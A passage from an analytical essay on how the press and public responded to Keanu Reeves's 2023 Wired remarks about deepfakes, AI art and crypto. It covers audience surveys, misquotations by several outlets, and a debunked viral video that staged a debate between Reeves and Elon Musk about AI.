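Reeves answered her by asking, "What's going to be presented to us?" Even if an unreal experience is as good as a real one, somebody has chosen it, perhaps to sell something or to keep people watching. They could both be right, because she was talking about what an experience is worth and he about who controls it. His point matters most when people don't know that anyone has made the choice.

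### Failing to notice and not caring

Reeves's story suggests that audiences are coming to accept things that aren't real. But people who enjoy an AI-made song may not know that AI made it, in which case their enjoyment doesn't show that they don't care.

In October 2025 the research company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people in eight countries for the music streaming service Deezer. Participants heard two AI-made songs and one human-made song, all unlabelled, and Deezer announced that 97% could not tell the difference. If passing meant judging all three songs correctly, about one person in eight would have passed by guessing. Only 3% passed, which suggests that many listeners believed the AI songs were made by humans.

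Many of the same people did care. In the survey, 52% said being unable to tell the difference made them uncomfortable, and 80% wanted clear labels on fully AI-made music. The teenager's view had some support too, since about two-thirds of streaming users said they would try such music at least once out of curiosity. Deezer has an interest in these findings because it labels AI music on its own service. People who object to AI music in a survey may also keep listening to it.

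One experiment avoids that last problem by varying the labels instead of asking people about them. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Lucas Bellaiche and colleagues showed people paintings that were all made by AI, but randomly labelled each one as made by a human or by AI. People rated the paintings labelled as human-made higher for liking, beauty, profundity and worth. Because the labels were random, they must have caused the difference. Viewers may have grown more used to AI pictures since then, and a lower rating does not mean that anyone would refuse to look.

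Esquire's interview with Mackenyu shows how strongly people can object when they know AI was used. The magazine said it had produced the answers with AI, and Kotaku (2026) reports that fans were angry anyway. One fan page reminded readers that "these answers are not his". People can enjoy an AI song without Cobain's involvement, but they read an interview with Mackenyu to learn what he thinks.

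## How the press and the public responded

Most people probably came across Reeves's remarks in short news stories rather than in Wired. Between 14 and 17 February 2023, those stories usually led with the word "scary" and the contract clause. Fox News ran Stanton's *Keanu Reeves talks going into 'deepfake land'* (2023) on the day the interview appeared. The trade paper Variety put "scary", the clause and the tear in one headline, which We Are Actors' *Keanu Reeves Says Deepfakes Are 'Scary'* reprints with the story.

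Several outlets based their reports on Variety's story. The Indian news agency ANI credited Variety in a report that ThePrint published as *Keanu Reeves refrains studios from making digital edits to his performances*. Lang (2023) wrote in *Keanu Reeves has a movie contract clause that bans studios*, on the British site LADbible, that Reeves had spoken to Variety, although Variety had only quoted Wired.

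Fewer outlets led with pay or corporate power. LaPierre's subheading used Reeves's remark about people who would rather not pay artists, and Neowin opened its summary with what AI means for artists and writers. Many others quoted the "corporatocracy" line lower down, but Stanton, The Independent and JoBlo's *Keanu Reeves calls deepfake technology "scary"* (2023) left it out, reporting his fear of the technology but not his complaint about the companies that own it.

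*'You Lose Your Agency'*, an article on the conservative American site The Western Journal, quoted more of the interview than most coverage did. It included the end of Reeves's answer about the metaverse, where he apologised for going on and then asked, "how do we defeat death?"

### Admirers and a cooler reading

Some writers praised Reeves's views before describing them. Kotaku credited him with a "streak" of the best opinions on technology. Italiano's *Of Course Keanu Reeves Has The Best Take On AI* called his view "predictably excellent" and quoted his remarks about a teenager and the "corporatocracy", but omitted his contract clause against digital edits to his performances. Uproxx reasoned that everyone else should probably worry if a kind man who had starred in films about machines taking over was worried, though acting in *The Matrix* doesn't make him an expert on AI.

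Lainey Gossip was just as fond of Reeves but less impressed by his remarks. It predicted that people would give them extra weight "because he is Neo", and called them "pretty much the baseline for concern." That description was fair. PetaPixel noted that a month earlier the actor Robert Pattinson had called a TikTok deepfake of himself "terrifying" and wondered about the future of his career. Reeves was unusual mainly because he had had a contract clause for years.

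Lainey Gossip also suggested that audiences might continue to prefer practical stunts. It pointed to *Top Gun: Maverick* (2022), which had real flight footage and starred Tom Cruise, whose "branding" was that he did his own stunts. Such branding matters because viewers who can't see the difference have to take the studio's word for it. Bellaiche and colleagues' experiment with randomly labelled paintings suggests that being told a person made something raises its appeal. Studios would therefore have reason both to keep using real stunts and to exaggerate how many they used.

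### What the reports got wrong

PetaPixel reported in its headline that Reeves's contract "bans" AI and deepfakes, though its article explained that he could give permission. We Got This Covered's *Keanu Reeves Fittingly Has a 'No Deepfakes' Clause in His Contracts* made the same mistake, and SlashFilm announced that he would "never" let anyone deepfake him into a film. Yet Reeves had willingly lent his likeness to *The Matrix Awakens*. The Independent correctly reported that he could consent, but described the clause as prohibiting "post-production edits", which would include removing a blink, a change he said he didn't mind.

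Other reports applied Reeves's reactions to different subjects. Business Insider's *Keanu Reeves says he has a clause in all his movie contracts* (2023) applied "scary" to the digital alteration of scenes. Reeves had used the word for deepfakes, and his reaction to the digitally added tear was a baffled "Huh?!" JoBlo described the tear as a possible threat to his career. The agency story in NZCity's *Keanu Reeves has slammed deepfakes as "scary"* (2023) introduced his comments by mentioning fake *Matrix*-themed pornography, which he did not bring up in his answer about deepfakes.

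Uproxx mistakenly credited Reeves with Watercutter's view that no bot would take over her interviews in her lifetime. It then quoted his warning about "next month", which contradicts that view.

The press misreported Reeves's remark about "a system of control and manipulation" more than any other. He was talking about the metaverse, but Variety left out the question about it and joined his answer to his comments about AI music with "Reeves continued". Lang then told readers that Reeves was describing "technologies like deepfakes". Kotaku, which cited Variety for the story of the tear, applied the remark to deepfakes and "artificial digital scarcity". SlashFilm made the reverse mistake and presented his answer about AI music as an attack on the metaverse.

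The Allard School of Law's blog avoided these problems by printing the questions, so readers could see what Reeves was answering. The day after the interview appeared, it posted the exchanges about the clause and Bruce Willis. The post included the MegaFon advertisement and a behind-the-scenes video, but no legal analysis.

### Cryptocurrency and NFTs

The financial press reported Reeves's much more cheerful remarks about cryptocurrency. Watercutter had said the gold coins used by the hit men in *John Wick* look like bitcoins, and Stahelski joked that the film-makers would take credit for that. When she added that cryptocurrency was having a tough time, Reeves said the ideas behind "an independent currency" were "amazing" and that volatility would lead to better safeguards.

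City AM's *The principle of crypto is amazing, declares Hollywood superstar Keanu Reeves* focused on his comments about cryptocurrency. International Business Times contrasted him with the investor Charlie Munger, then 99, who had just called digital currency "worthless". Neither article mentioned the contract clause or quoted Reeves's remarks on deepfakes.

Some of these outlets made Reeves sound more enthusiastic than he was. The Cryptonomist reported that he found both cryptocurrencies and NFTs "incredible", though he had only listed NFT art among the things that were "cool", just before warning about the corporatocracy. Benzinga's *From 'The Matrix' To The Metaverse* moved that warning into a separate paragraph and put "I think" in front of "it's cool". City AM said he seemed keen to explore the metaverse and then quoted him calling it a system of control. crypto.news' *Keanu Reeves amazed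 by idea of cryptocurrency* listed the metaverse among the things he supported, though it later reported his scepticism.

Reeves's record on NFTs was mixed. In December 2021, Alex Heath of The Verge told him that 300,000 people had queued online for 100,000 *Matrix* NFTs. When Heath described digital scarcity in terms of things that can't be copied, Reeves cut in with "that are easily reproduced" and burst out laughing. According to Complex, fans loved the clip.

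Six months later Reeves and Alexandra Grant became advisers to the Futureverse Foundation, an artists' charity set up by Non-Fungible Labs, a New Zealand NFT company. MobileSyrup's *Canadian actor Keanu Reeves changes mind on NFTs, joins NFT project* (2022) reported that Grant would help artists make NFTs they could sell. Some outlets then accused Reeves of inconsistency. Market Realist's *Keanu Reeves Seems To Have Changed His Mind About NFTs* called the move "a complete 180", and Gizmodo's *Oh No* said it was odd that the star of *The Matrix* had joined a conversation about profiting from a digital world.

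Exmundo (2022) defended Reeves in *People Are Really Mad at Keanu Reeves for Using NFTs for Charity*, published on nft now, a site that covers the NFT business. Exmundo argued that Reeves had laughed at digital collectibles, not at raising money for charity. The distinction is real, but an artist can only earn money from an NFT if buyers value owning the original of something that anyone can copy, which was the idea Reeves had laughed at.

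Reeves played down his advisory role with the foundation when Wired asked about it. He said that Grant was the one who was really interested and that he was "kind of riding her coattails". The accusation had faded by then. SlashFilm mentioned the role alongside his criticism of the metaverse without objecting. Benzinga treated his change of mind as good news, while Kotaku praised him for scoffing at NFTs and didn't mention the foundation.

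Reeves's views are more consistent if his main concern is control. A currency that no company or government runs would appeal to someone who distrusts a corporatocracy, and in 2021 he pleaded that Facebook not be the one to invent the metaverse. His link to Non-Fungible Labs fits this explanation less well, because the company has its own NFTs to sell.

### What readers wrote

There is little evidence of how ordinary readers responded to the Wired interview in February 2023. One reader, zerorequiem0x, posted *Keanu Reeves Praises Bitcoin and the "Ideas Behind an Independent Currency"* on Steemit, a blogging site that rewards its users in cryptocurrency. zerorequiem0x quoted the exchange about cryptocurrency approvingly, asked whether celebrity interest would bring in more users, and mentioned AI only in a list of the interview's other topics. The post was written by a cryptocurrency fan for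 other fans, so it isn't evidence of how the wider public responded.

Dissent is easier to find in 2022, when it concerned NFTs. In the comments on TechSpot's *Keanu Reeves appears to have changed his mind about NFTs*, one person joked that Reeves had been living in an artificial reality for twenty years. Another thought the technology could help curb identity theft. A third pointed out that an NFT usually holds only a web address for the picture, and that some of those addresses had already stopped working. These were a handful of people on a technology forum, and they were not responding to his remarks about deepfakes.

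### The quotations return

When Reeves talked about fake endorsements on Today in October 2025, reporters added material from the Wired interview to their stories. 80 Level repeated his lines about deepfakes. Geo News' *Keanu Reeves speaks out against deepfakes* (2025) was mostly about those lines and never mentioned that they were more than two and a half years old. There, "you lose your agency" reads as a comment on strangers faking Reeves, but he had been answering a question about Bruce Willis. Geo News also misquoted "not a lot of fun" as "not so much fun at all", though it quoted the phrase correctly further down.

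The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, filed the October coverage in its public record of AI incidents, with a summary labelled "AI generated".

### The debate with Elon Musk

In spring 2025 a story spread that Reeves had beaten the technology billionaire Elon Musk in a live televised debate about AI. jahojariaho (2025) published one version, *Keanu Reeves SHUTS DOWN Elon Musk on Live TV*, on the newsletter site Substack on 16 March. In it, Musk dismisses Hollywood as nostalgia and screens an AI-made film starring a digital Reeves, but the crowd cheers Reeves and Musk ends up speechless. The author then analyses the two men's philosophies as if the debate had happened. The counters on the page read 28,653, 3,268 and 4,970, which on Substack are normally likes, comments and shares.

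Reeves and Elon Musk never debated AI. Snopes' *No proof Keanu Reeves debated Elon Musk about AI* (2025) traced the claim to an hour-long video on Voices of Change, a YouTube channel that specialises in made-up clashes between Reeves and other celebrities. Soap Central's *Did Keanu Reeves and Elon Musk debate in viral video?* dates the video to 2 March, two weeks before the Substack article. One of the video's two visuals shows the men standing at a high table, and the other shows them sitting in armchairs, apparently in a different studio.

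Two detection programs rated the narration as fake. Of two others that checked the pictures, one put the chance of a deepfake at 99% and the other rated AI use as unlikely. The lack of any credible report of the debate is better evidence that it was fake. Snopes found no news coverage, no recent photographs of Musk and Reeves together and no post about it from Musk, who posts often. Malashenko (2025), in *Elon Musk Did NOT 'Clash' With Keanu Reeves On Live TV*, also found no reports while checking a different video, which showed a single still image throughout.

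Around 8 April, an English translation of a German post about the debate began circulating on X. Sportskeeda's *Is the Keanu Reeves and Elon Musk debate video on AI real* traces the story to the German account and notes that the account describes itself as satire. Snopes is more likely to be right about the origin, since the video had already been online for five weeks. Readers of the translation could easily miss the warning on the German profile, just as many TikTok users had missed the word "parody" on "unreal_keanu".

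The Substack article misrepresents Reeves's opinions roughly as the added tear misrepresented his acting, because readers take its invented dialogue for something he chose to say. The article contains no faked voice, and the dialogue would have the same effect without the picture at the top. The invented Reeves has been investing in AI for five years and insists that it "can't replicate the soul". In the Wired interview, Reeves told Watercutter that a bot might be doing her job within a month, and thought it was "cool" that software could combine influences as artists do. The invented Reeves also asks who will control the future, which is close enough to his real worry about the corporatocracy to make the rest easier to believe.

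Written fakes are also harder to test. Snopes ran the opening of the video's narration through an AI-text detector, which classified it as human-written. Even if that is correct, the quotation could still be fake, because people invent quotations too. In February 2016 a Facebook fan page credited Reeves with a long speech that PolitiFact could find no record of him giving. According to the page's description, he was allowed to post there himself. His publicist replied that he used no social media, and had the page taken down.

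To give readers something Reeves really had said about AI, Snopes closed its article with his 2023 comments to Wired.
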